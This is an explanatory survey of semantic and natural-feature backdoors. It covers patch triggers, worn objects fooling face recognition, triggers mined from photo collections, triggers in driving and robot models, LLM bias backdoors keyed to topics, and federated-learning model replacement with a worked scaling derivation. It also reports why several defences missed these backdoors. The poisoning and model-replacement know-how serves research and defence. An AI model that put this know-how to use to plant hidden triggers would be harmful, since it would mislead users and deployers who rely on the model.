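# Semantic and subpopulation backdoors: natural features as hidden triggers in vision and language models

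## What a backdoor is and when its trigger is a natural feature

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The best-known triggers are artificial, such as a small coloured square stamped on a photograph or a rare word inserted into a sentence. But a trigger can also be a feature that occurs naturally in photographs or text, such as the colour of a car, a pair of sunglasses or the name of a politician. Researchers usually call these triggers semantic, but they disagree about what the term covers. Backdoors that fit different definitions can differ in who can activate them and how likely anyone is to notice them.

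Much of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list ("stop sign", "speed limit"). Training sets a classifier's weights, the adjustable values it uses to compute its answer. A training program runs labelled examples through the model, uses a loss function to measure how far the answers are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are true or whether the developer wanted the model to learn a particular pattern. If every stop sign with a yellow sticker is labelled "speed limit", a model lowers its loss by learning that exception as well as the general rule for stop signs. In data poisoning, someone exploits this by adding or altering training examples to change what the trained model does. The target behaviour is usually one chosen label for a classifier and a kind of answer for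 a language model, such as a hostile tone whenever a user asks about a certain company.

### The 2017 baseline: a patch in the corner

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented the version of the attack to which later researchers compare their own. Its concern was outsourced training, in which a customer sends a training set and a network design to a cloud company, gets weights back, and accepts them if the model scores well enough on the customer's private test data. A dishonest company therefore wants a model that passes this test but misbehaves when the trigger is present. If the company could change the design, it could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. Because the customer has fixed the design, the original network's weights have to handle both the normal task and the trigger.

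Gu and colleagues first experimented on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which their unpoisoned network was 99.5% accurate. They copied randomly chosen training images, lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and retrained. They did this for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell. On images with the bright pixel, the models gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. The attack still worked when the doctored copies made up only 10% of the training set. They also checked that the corner is dark in every original MNIST image, so that no clean digit could set off the backdoor.

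The second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs and triggers the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each of the three backdoored models classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the model without a backdoor, and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the models with the square, bomb and flower backdoors. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further with the bomb backdoor, from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might well have caught. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

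Papers usually report such results with three numbers, which *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. Let f be the model, x an input with correct label y, t the label the attacker wants, and T the operation that adds the trigger.

- Clean accuracy is Pr[f(x) = y], the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right.
- Attack success rate is Pr[f(T(x)) = t], the share of test inputs that the model assigns to the target label once they carry the trigger.
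- Poisoning rate is the number of poisoned training examples divided by the size of the training set.

### A transformation or a condition

The formula for attack success rate requires an operation T, which exists for a patch trigger. T turns a clean image x into an altered image T(x), and someone has to apply it to every input they want the model to get wrong.

A semantic trigger is better described as a yes/no condition g(x), such as "the picture shows a green car", which equals 1 if the input has the feature and 0 if not. Inputs that nobody has altered may already satisfy it. Gu and colleagues defined a trigger through a yes/no function of the input, which was broad enough to include car colours, but every trigger they built was a mark added to an image. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) use one symbol for the condition and another for the operation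 that creates triggered inputs. The inputs created with a pixel pattern do not overlap with natural inputs, as when the pattern is placed in the dark corner of an MNIST image, whereas the inputs that contain a semantic trigger are a subset of the natural ones.

That overlap is a disadvantage for the attacker because it lowers the model's clean accuracy. If a share q of ordinary inputs satisfies g, a backdoor that works every time makes the model wrong on all of those inputs except the ones that already belong to the target class, so clean accuracy falls by at most q. The feature therefore has to be rare. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make the same point by describing two tasks that contradict each other wherever the trigger occurs.

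*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) used green cars as a trigger in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. It reports 30 green cars in the dataset, or 0.05% of the images. A model that gets every green car wrong, and is otherwise unchanged, loses about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. If green cars are spread evenly, that is about five of the 10,000 images reserved for testing. For a model that is 95% accurate, the standard error on 10,000 test images is about 0.22 points, so nobody would notice the loss from the overall score. A tester would have to sort the cars by colour first, and would need a reason to do so. If the trigger had been a feature of one picture in twenty, the loss could have reached five points, and the customer would have rejected the model.

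For a semantic trigger, attack success rate becomes Pr[f(x) = t | g(x) = 1], the share of inputs with the feature that get the target label. Testers can't create these inputs by stamping a patch on the whole test set. They have to find or simulate them, and if the feature is rare, there may be only a handful to find. The rate is also hard to interpret without a clean model's rate on the same inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a classifier of film reviews to label any review positive if it mentions the director Ed Wood. The backdoored model did so 98% of the time, but a clean model already labeled 53% of the same inputs positive. For a stamped pixel in a thousand-class image model, the clean model's rate was 0%.

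A semantic trigger is harder to measure and reduces accuracy, but an attacker may still accept it, mainly because it works without tampering with the input. An attacker who can edit the input when the model is used hardly needs a backdoor, since a suitably computed patch can fool many models that nobody has tampered with. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore consider pixel-pattern backdoors worse for the attacker, because they require tampering with both the model and the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants cars to read a particular advertisement as a stop sign. A backdoor makes every car running the model misread the advertisement, so he doesn't have to doctor hundreds of billboards.

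They call semantic backdoors strictly more powerful for this reason. That seems right about the access an attacker needs, but less right about the control he has. If strangers' photographs can set off the backdoor, the attacker does not choose when it fires, and a user may discover it by accident. Bagdasaryan and colleagues allow for this by letting the attacker pick something that only he owns, such as an unusual hat. Such a hat is a physical trigger, meaning a real object present in the scene when the picture is taken. Papers classify physical triggers differently. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count them as semantic because nobody edits the digital image, whereas Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov group them with pixel patterns because somebody has to arrange the scene. The useful test is whether people turn up with the object unprompted, as they do with sunglasses but not with a one-off sticker.

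### Who is in a position to plant one

An attacker can plant a backdoor without training the model. In the narrowest setting, the attacker only contributes data. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who can poison the training set but has no access to the weights. With a natural trigger, the attacker may not need to edit any images, only to put false labels on pictures that already contain the trigger object. Data poisoning can still be demanding. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), which studies face recognition, assumes that the attacker can photograph people from the dataset wearing the trigger object and can poison every class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider data poisoning infeasible when a company generates its own data, for example with secured cameras.

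Federated learning gives attackers a different way to plant a backdoor. Many participants, typically phones, train a model on their own data, and a server averages their updates. An attacker who takes over one phone has little of the data but completely controls the training on that phone.

An attacker who supplies the trained model has the most freedom. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studies a model builder who wants to sway the public for ideological reasons and releases a slanted model on a sharing platform. Earlier work mostly kept the poisoning rate at 5% or lower so that the builder would not notice, but this limit doesn't apply when the builder is the attacker. Retraining by the customer does not always remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored American traffic-sign model to Swedish signs, the new model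 scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered another possible attacker, someone who writes training code. This attacker puts malicious code in the function that computes the loss, and the code creates poisoned examples during training. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model. The researchers observed that the test suites of three popular code libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its values.

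| Who plants the backdoor | What the party controls in training | Must it touch the input at use? |
|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Some examples and their labels; neither the training procedure nor the weights | Yes for a stamped patch. No for an object that people already wear or own |
| Federated participant | Its own data, training settings and submitted update; neither the averaging nor other participants' training | Yes for a pixel pattern. No for a car colour |
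| Supplier of a trained model or training service | Data, settings and weights; the customer may fix the network design and keep a private test set | Yes for a sticker on a sign. No for a topic that users raise themselves |
| Author of training code | The loss computation; neither the real data nor the finished model | Yes for a pixel pattern. No for a name that reviewers write anyway |
| Nobody | Nothing; the model picks up the association from ordinary data | No if the feature occurs by itself. Yes if someone exploits the flaw with an added pattern |

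### Competing uses of "semantic" and "natural"

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced semantic backdoors in 2018, describing them as backdoors that work on unmodified digital inputs. Other authors have since given the term at least three more meanings.

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats a semantic trigger as a realistic edit. According to the paper, earlier attackers had to search a dataset for pictures that happened to contain the trigger, paste it in by hand, or take new photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues instead use a generative model to add the trigger, such as a red flower in a photograph of a dog. Because this alters the pictures, the trigger is a transformation during training. When the model is in use, a real red flower in front of the camera also works, so the trigger is then a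 condition that an unedited photograph can satisfy. It therefore makes sense to ask separately, for training and for use, whether a trigger is a transformation or a condition.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, define semantic backdoors differently. Their attacker takes a set of natural images unrelated to the task and adds them to one class, so that the model accepts them as members of it. The added images need not share any feature except their source. Ordinary test sets for the task contain few or no such images, so the backdoor barely lowers clean accuracy, however well it works. Berta and colleagues think an outsider could hardly plant such a backdoor by publishing poisoned data, since the images would look out of place, so they assume the attacker is the model's creator.

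In work on language, "semantic" tends to refer to a text's topic or meaning rather than its wording. Das and colleagues contrast semantic triggers, such as any question about a given politician, with "syntactic" or token triggers, which are specific words or strings that work whatever the text is about. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same idea to image generators. Its attack responds to a prompt's meaning across different phrasings, with a reported success rate of 100%. Prompts that kept only part of that meaning generally triggered the attack less often the further they strayed from it. These definitions classify some triggers differently from the 2018 one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count "Ed Wood" as semantic because reviewers write the name without prompting, but by the criterion of Das and colleagues it would be syntactic because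 it is a fixed string.

Two papers from 2022 use "natural backdoor" for nearly opposite things. Wenger and colleagues search existing photo collections for objects that often appear together, then relabel the pictures to turn one of the objects into a trigger. For example, they label every table with a pencil on it a "chair", so that the pencil becomes the trigger. The trigger is a natural object, but the backdoor is planted deliberately. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to weaknesses in models that nobody has poisoned. These backdoors arise on their own, but an attacker must still apply a fixed transformation to the input, often an artificial patch, to exploit them.

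Some attacks described as semantic do not use natural triggers. The attack in *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (Chen, 2024) takes "semantic features" from the deeper layers of a neural network, reweights them, and encodes the result in the image as changes too slight to see. A person looking at the poisoned image could not name the trigger, and no camera would record it by chance. In the terms used above, the attack applies a transformation T.

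## From 2017: worn and placed objects as triggers in images

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied triggers that an attacker could wear to fool a face recognition system, such as one that controls entry to an office. They assumed an insider who can add a few dozen pictures to the training set but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. The insider wants the system to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a particular colleague who has access to most rooms. They tested the attack with glasses pasted onto pictures and with real glasses worn in front of a camera. The attack worked much less well with real glasses.

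### Glasses, bandanas and earrings

The training set held about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Chen and colleagues made the poisoned examples by pasting internet pictures of purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses onto faces and labeling all these faces with the target's name. With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned examples, or about 0.01% of the training set, produced an attack success rate of around 90%. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned model. Only the particular pair used in the poisoned examples set off the backdoor, so people who happened to wear other glasses would not have exposed it.

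Someone checking the training pictures might still notice the same purple sunglasses on dozens of faces labeled with one name. To reduce this risk, the researchers blended the glasses in at 20% opacity during training and showed them at full opacity only in the test. The sunglasses still worked with 57 pictures. With the same number of pictures, large black-framed glasses worked only 7% of the time. They needed roughly ten times as many pictures to match the sunglasses, perhaps because thin frames change less of the area around the eyes.

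For the physical test, the researchers photographed five friends wearing real black sunglasses and real red-framed reading glasses, from five angles with each pair, for 50 photographs in all. They found that the training set had to include both real photographs and edited pictures. Each model was trained on 20 photographs of four of the friends plus up to 180 edited pictures, then tested on five photographs of the fifth friend, whose face was not in the training set. With the sunglasses, 20 edited pictures were enough for two of the five people to trigger the backdoor in every photograph. The other three stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned pictures in total. The reading glasses were less effective, though with 80 poisoned pictures at least one photograph of each person triggered the backdoor. These success rates are rough because a single photograph changes a person's rate by 20 percentage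 points.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reported a much larger test with real objects. A team at the University of Chicago photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven cheap objects. Of the 3,205 photographs, 2,670 show an object. The team adapted three pretrained face-recognition networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet) to recognize the volunteers, with a poisoning rate of 25%, and repeated the attack with each volunteer as the target.

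| Object | Success, VGG16 | Success, ResNet50 | Success, DenseNet | Clean accuracy, VGG16 | Clean accuracy, ResNet50 | Clean accuracy, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
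| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% | 92% | 89% | 63% |

The sunglasses had a negligible effect on clean accuracy, as the team says of its triggers generally, but stickers or tattoos lowered the accuracy of ResNet50 and DenseNet by 7 to 10 points. A customer who knew a clean model's usual accuracy would notice that drop. The attack also required poisoning 15% to 25% of the training data, while Chen and colleagues used a few dozen pictures among 600,000. The test photographs show the same ten people as the training photographs, so it remains unclear how well the attack would work if a stranger wore the bandana.

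The earrings failed because people wear them beside the face, where a network trained to tell faces apart is less sensitive. The team mapped which parts of a picture a network relies on and found that even the model with the earring backdoor relied on facial features. Moving the triggers off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 69% for earrings, from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana. In their survey of vision backdoors, Abbasi and colleagues add that physical triggers are also sensitive to viewpoint and image quality. In the Chicago tests, though, the sunglasses and bandana kept working under blur, compression and noise that noticeably lowered clean accuracy.

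Two further experiments limited what the attacker could use. In the first, the team added 65 public figures to the ten volunteers, made a public figure the target, and let the attacker poison only the volunteers' pictures. The sunglasses still worked every time and the bandana 98% of the time, but the stickers fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. In the second, the team pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto the training pictures and tested with people who really wore them. Success with the real objects closely followed success with the pasted ones. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that an attacker also needs real photographs. The Chicago attack poisoned far more of the training set, up to 40%, and used familiar faces. Either could explain the difference.

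### Why four defences missed the worn objects

The Chicago team also tried four defences that their designers had tested only on digital patterns. Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion, a search for a small change that sends many inputs to one label. It flagged 60% of the models with a sticker backdoor, 30% with tape, 10% with sunglasses and none with tattoos or a bandana. STRIP runs while the model is in use, blending each incoming picture with clean ones. It flags the picture if the model's answer hardly changes, since a strong trigger should still work after blending. With a false alarm rate of 5% on clean inputs, it caught between 11% and 41% of the triggered ones, because a photographed bandana fades in the blend along with the rest of the face.

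The remaining two defences look for poisoned training pictures by the neuron activations they produce inside the model. Activation Clustering found 41% to 54% of the poisoned pictures, depending on the object, but it also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones, which is worse than picking at random. Spectral Signatures found a little over 40% of the poisoned pictures, and removing the pictures it flagged and retraining the model reduced attack success by less than 2%. Both methods assume that a trigger activates different neurons from clean input, but with worn objects the activated neurons overlapped heavily, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. The team suggests that real objects may already be among the features that a network uses for clean pictures, whereas a stamped pattern is not.

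People wear a limited range of things on their heads, which helps a defender of a face-recognition system narrow the search for a trigger. Raj, Pal and Arora test a fixed set of accessories and rank them as suspected triggers in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025, first presented at a conference in 2021). The true trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, was among the top five 74% of the time, against 56% for a brute-force search. An attacker who knows the list can choose something that isn't on it. In 2022 the Chicago researchers knew of no other defence designed for physical triggers.

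### Triggers already present in photo collections

Taking 3,000 photographs is slow and limits research to objects the team has at hand. Wenger and colleagues, largely the same Chicago group, therefore relabelled pictures from existing collections and developed a method for finding usable triggers in them.

Their method needs a list of all the objects in each picture. Open Images, a public collection of 1.7 million pictures, comes with these lists and averages almost ten objects per picture. ImageNet, with 1.3 million pictures, labels only one object in each, so they used another model's guesses and kept those above a confidence of 0.994. On 20 pictures that they labelled by hand, this cut-off produced 14 false labels and missed 16 objects, so the ImageNet results rest on noisy data.

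1. For every pair of objects i and j, count the pictures that contain both. Call this number M_ij.
2. Build a graph with one vertex for each object. Join two vertices by an edge if M_ij is at least 15, and give the edge the weight M_ij. Pairs that rarely meet thus drop out.
3. Rank the vertices by centrality, a measure of how well connected each one is, and take the top ones as candidate triggers. The simplest version adds up the weights of a vertex's edges. Betweenness centrality adds up, over all pairs of other vertices j and k, the fraction σ_jk(i)/σ_jk, where σ_jk is the number of shortest paths from j to k and σ_jk(i) is the number of those that pass through i.
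4. For each candidate trigger, keep only the objects that share an edge with it. These are the classes that the trigger could poison. The user can set a second, higher threshold here to prune weak links.
5. Among these classes, look for the largest group in which no two share an edge, known as a maximum independent set. Finding it exactly takes too long on a large graph, so the program repeatedly runs a quicker algorithm that builds groups to which no further class can be added.
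6. Build the training set. Pictures of a chosen class without the trigger keep their label, and pictures of the class with the trigger get the target label.

Step 5 prevents the model from learning the wrong trigger. Suppose jeans are the intended trigger and the classes include motorcycles and helmets. Many relabelled motorcycle pictures would also show a helmet, so the model might associate the target label with the helmet.

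Wenger and colleagues kept only triggers that left at least five classes, each with at least 200 clean pictures and 50 containing the trigger. They also excluded human triggers such as hands and eyes, which appear in pictures by accident and would activate the backdoor unintentionally. Many triggers remained. In Open Images, jeans could serve as a trigger in pictures of guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, high heels, scarves, skateboards, balloons and horses. In ImageNet, a chain-link fence could serve as a trigger in pictures of baseball players, pickup trucks, tigers, cougars and red wolves, presumably because visitors photographed the animals at zoos.

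With a fifth of the training data poisoned, the models trained on Open Images gave the target label to 68% of pictures with the trigger. Their clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. On ImageNet, the attack success rate was 58%, and clean accuracy fell from 81% to 70%. Without step 5, clean accuracy dropped further, to 58% on Open Images and 59% on ImageNet. The attack success rate fell to 63% on Open Images but rose to 71% on ImageNet, so the independent set mainly protects clean accuracy.

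The paper describes these models as behaviourally equivalent to ones trained on purpose-made photographs, which seems generous given that sunglasses reached 94% to 100% attack success. The tasks and triggers differ. The volunteers all wore the same few objects, whereas the jeans in Open Images vary and are often in the background, so the model has to learn the whole category. This did not make the four defences more effective. Neural Cleanse identified the target label in 16% of the models, Activation Clustering found about 10% of the poisoned pictures, and STRIP found 4%. Spectral Signatures found 65%, but retraining without the pictures it flagged lowered attack success by only 4% on average.

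A dataset poisoned in this way contains no doctored pictures, but checking labels by hand would still turn up false ones at this poisoning rate. If a fifth of the pictures have a false label, a random sample of 20 will include at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Unpoisoned datasets contain wrong labels too, so the auditor also has to check whether the errors cluster around one object. The co-occurrence graph would help, since it shows which objects appear with enough classes to serve as triggers. For each of the most central objects, an auditor could compare the share of wrong labels in pictures with and without it. Wenger and colleagues propose using the graph to look for spurious correlations and biases, and they warn that it is only as reliable as the object labels behind it.

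### Smiles and motorbikes added by software

An attacker who can't find enough pictures with a natural feature can generate them with software. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* to attack models that classify a face as real or AI-generated. Their attacker wants fake faces to pass as real. He doesn't know the detector or its training data, but he can get pictures into the training set, for instance because the developer collects them from the internet.

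An image generator G turns a list of numbers w, the latent code, into a face. Adding a fixed vector t to the code changes the same feature in every face, so G(w + t) might be the face of G(w) with a broader smile. The attacker contributes fake faces made with t, labelled as real, and faces made from the same codes without t, correctly labelled as fake. Han and colleagues found that without the correctly labelled faces, the detector tended to accept everything from the attacker's generator, whether or not it was made with t.

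The smile has to be unusual, for the same reason the green cars had to be rare. Han and colleagues measured how broad a smile is by dividing the area of the mouth by the area of the face. Most faces in the original dataset score between 0 and 0.025, and the trigger smiles score higher. The broader they made the smile, the better the attack worked and the less it affected the detector's other answers. Combining a broad smile with a very young face further reduces the overlap with ordinary faces. In another version of the attack, an optimisation program chooses t and produces a rough skin texture that few people would think of as a trigger.

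They report success rates above 99% with less than 3% of the data poisoned and a loss of accuracy below 0.2%. The results are on generated pictures, which make a fair test of this attack because the attacker would submit generated pictures too.

Pasted objects are a less faithful substitute for real ones when the trigger is meant to stand in a street. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) attacked semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. In one dataset of street scenes, they aimed to make the model label riders as road when a motorbike is present. To make a poisoned example, the attacker cuts a motorbike out of one picture, pastes it into another and relabels the rider's pixels as road.

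According to Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, earlier segmentation attacks with natural triggers had low success rates for two reasons. Natural triggers give a weaker signal than artificial patterns. Segmentation models also use an object's surroundings to identify it, and a rider-shaped piece of road in the middle of a street contradicts what the model has learned about where roads are. To address this, they give a few of the rider's pixels the labels of things that usually occur near roads, such as pavement and cars. They change four pixels for each of five such classes in 256-by-256-pixel images.

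Their results table covers 18 combinations of network and dataset. On average, the earlier attack with a natural object succeeds on 83% of the relevant pixels, a rival attack with a cartoon patch on 94%, and ConSeg on 98%. The first two figures fit the claim about weak signals but don't establish it, since the two attacks differ in more than their triggers. ConSeg also uses a natural object, and changing a few labels was enough for it to overtake the patch, which counts against reading the claim too strongly. With all other settings the same, the extra labels raised success on every network tested.

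The natural object makes the poisoned pictures harder to detect. A classifier trained to recognise them by their image frequencies was right 87% of the time for the cartoon patch and 49% for ConSeg, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers pasted in motorbikes that the model hadn't seen, some of them from another dataset, the attack's success rate stayed at about 94%, so the model may have learned to react to motorbikes in general. But every motorbike in the test was a cut-out, so the model may instead have learned some trace of the pasting that a motorbike photographed in the scene would not have.

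### Red balloons, mugs and open drawers

Since 2024 researchers have tried similar triggers on models that advise or control machines. Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The model recommends an action based on the camera image, and a conventional planning program turns the recommendation into control signals. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) assumed that a dishonest outside company supplies the model. Their triggers were a traffic cone, a football, a balloon, a rose and a fire hydrant, which were meant to make the model advise sudden braking or acceleration.

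Ni and colleagues used an image-editing program to insert the object into road scenes. A second program rewrote the model's normal answer to recommend the dangerous action but otherwise suit the scene. They then trained the model on each edited scene and its rewritten answer, together with the original scene and answer. The two pairs differ only in the object and the recommended action, so the model learns to link them from fewer examples.

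They tested the model on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and on pictures they had gathered themselves. When a pedestrian held a red balloon, the model advised sudden acceleration 92% of the time. They also report a "false attack rate" of 0.3% on real-world data. If that is the share of scenes without a balloon in which the model gives the same advice, a car that consulted the model once a second would get such advice about every six minutes on average. A test driver would probably notice this before the car encountered a pedestrian with a balloon. The 92% figure covers only the model's written advice, and a planning program with its own collision checks might not act on it.

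Vision-language-action models take a camera image and an instruction, such as to put a bowl on a plate, and directly output the movements of a robot arm. *BadVLA* (2025) uses common objects, such as a mug or a red cylinder, as triggers in simulated tasks. When the object is in view, the arm strays from its direct path and fails the task.

An attacker might instead want to choose what the robot does. The attack in *AttackVLA* (2025) makes the robot carry out a long, predetermined sequence of movements. It requires both an object in view and a certain phrase in the instruction, so the object alone should not trigger it. The researchers tested it on physical robots as well as in simulation, making it one of the few attacks since the Chicago photographs to use a real object in a real scene.

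In both attacks, someone still has to bring the object. *FlowHijack* (2026) criticises earlier robot triggers as conspicuous and instead uses the state of an object that already belongs in the scene, such as an upside-down cup in a kitchen or an open desk drawer. Like g(x) for the green cars, this trigger is a condition, checked against what the camera sees at a given moment. The attacker still makes the training data by altering clean recordings to meet the condition. Once the robot is in use, anyone who leaves the drawer open can set off the backdoor without knowing it exists. A tester can also set it off unknowingly, and open drawers and upturned cups are easy to include in tests of a household robot.

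## From 2018: rare natural features as triggers in federated learning

Most of the attackers who used sunglasses, balloons or mugs as triggers either poisoned a sizeable part of the training data or supplied the finished model. A participant in federated learning may hold only a few hundred examples out of millions, but it fully controls its own training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that a single participant could use this control to plant a backdoor in one round. How long the backdoor lasted depended largely on how rare the trigger was.

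### One round of averaging

Companies use federated learning for tasks such as predicting the next word on a phone keyboard, where the training data are private messages that stay on the phones. A central server holds the joint model, with weights G, and improves it in rounds.

1. The server picks m of the n participants at random and sends them G.
2. Each participant i trains the model on its own data and ends up with local weights L_i.
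3. Each participant sends back the difference L_i − G, called its update.
4. The server adds up the updates, scales the sum and adds it to the joint model:

G_new = G + (η/n) × Σ(L_i − G)

The number η controls how far the joint model moves in a round. If η = n/m, the new joint model is the plain average of the m local models. Smaller values move it part of the way toward that average.

An update can reveal information about the data used to compute it, so some systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. This also prevents the server from noticing a strange update or tracing it to the participant who sent it.

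### Green cars and chosen sentence endings

In the image experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 simulated participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The attacker wanted the joint model to classify certain cars as birds. The researchers chose three features that the dataset already contained: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) and a vertically striped wall behind the car (12). They gave the attacker all the training images with these features. According to the paper, the attack still succeeds if honest participants have similar images, but the joint model loses the backdoor sooner.

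The second experiment used a word predictor trained on Reddit posts. Each of the 83,293 users was one participant, with 247 posts on average, and 100 participants trained in each round. The attacker chose the beginning of a sentence and the word the model should suggest next, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" or "Bing" after "search online using". These triggers are fixed strings, but users may type them unprompted. The researchers suggest that even one recommended word could change someone's opinion of a brand or a person.

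Bagdasaryan and colleagues call semantic triggers strictly more powerful than pixel patterns because the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. The experiments also point to a practical advantage, since the attacker needed to train on only 640 clean images to plant the green-car trigger. A pixel pattern required 20,000, because with fewer clean images the model labeled almost every image a bird.

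### Deriving model replacement

Suppose the attacker simply trains on mislabelled green cars and submits the result. Take one weight in a toy system with n = 10 participants, three of whom train in each round, and η = 1. The weight is currently 2.0, and the attacker's backdoored model needs it to be 2.5. Two honest participants return 2.1 and 1.9. The server computes

2.0 + (1/10) × (0.5 + 0.1 − 0.1) = 2.05

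The weight has moved a tenth of the way, and later rounds without the attacker will tend to move it back. This is why ordinary data poisoning works poorly in federated learning.

The attacker can instead work backwards from the averaging formula. Let X be the backdoored model that he wants the server to end up with. If the honest updates add up to roughly zero, his own update has to satisfy (η/n)(L − G) = X − G, which gives

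L = G + (n/η)(X − G)

He therefore multiplies his change by n/η, which is 10 in the toy system. He submits 2.0 + 10 × 0.5 = 7.0, and the server computes

2.0 + (1/10) × (5.0 + 0.1 − 0.1) = 2.5

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. The factor was 100 in both their experiments, but lower factors also produced high success rates. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the factor each round and check whether the joint model has the backdoor.

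The derivation depends on the honest updates cancelling out. Early in training they don't, because all participants need the model to learn the same things, such as frequent words and basic shapes, so their updates point the same way. If both honest participants in the toy system had returned 2.3, the weight would have ended at 2.56. Once the model has converged, no small change in the weights would lower the participants' total loss, so participants whose data favour a higher value for a given weight balance those whose data favour a lower one. The cancellation is only approximate because the server samples a few participants at a time. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted very early soon disappeared, whereas those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

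### Immediate success, then fading

When one attacker took part in one round, the attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100%, and accuracy on the main task did not change. Data poisoning in a single round failed to plant the backdoor. The attacker could also plant ten sentence endings at once. Each worked at least 90% of the time, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

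The researchers also varied the share of participants the attacker controlled and averaged the success rate over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, controlling 1% of participants with model replacement worked as well as controlling 20% with data poisoning. For the word predictor, about 8 of 80,000 participants were enough for an average success rate of 50%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many a data-poisoning attacker would need, with 400 in the introduction and 2.5%, or 2,000, in the results section. Both are at least 50 times as many as model replacement needs. Because the server picks 100 participants per round, it would pick one of the 8 attackers about once in 100 rounds, so this result also comes from roughly one malicious update per run.

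After the attack, honest participants continue to train the model and gradually overwrite the backdoor. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one. The researchers suspect that green cars look more like the honest participants' own images, so those participants' updates change the weights that the backdoor relies on. In the word predictor, backdoors with a common opening faded sooner. Even a weak one, which suggested "Jeep" after "like driving", worked for more than 20 rounds. Attackers therefore have a second reason to choose a rare trigger, besides keeping clean accuracy high.

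On CIFAR-10 the success rate dropped shortly after the attack and then recovered. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's small training steps, which produce a backdoored model close to the current joint model. Most nearby models lack the backdoor, and the honest participants' larger steps soon move the joint model to one of those. But the joint model has already moved towards the backdoor and tends to end up at a backdoored version. The word predictor showed no such drop. About 94% of its weights represent individual words, and a participant updates only those for words in its own posts, so the weights for words in a rare sentence can stay unchanged for many rounds.

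### Three held-out photographs

A high success rate would mean little if the model had only memorised the attacker's photographs, because the backdoor would then rarely work on photographs of other green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on photographs that the attacker had not trained on, but they had very few of them.

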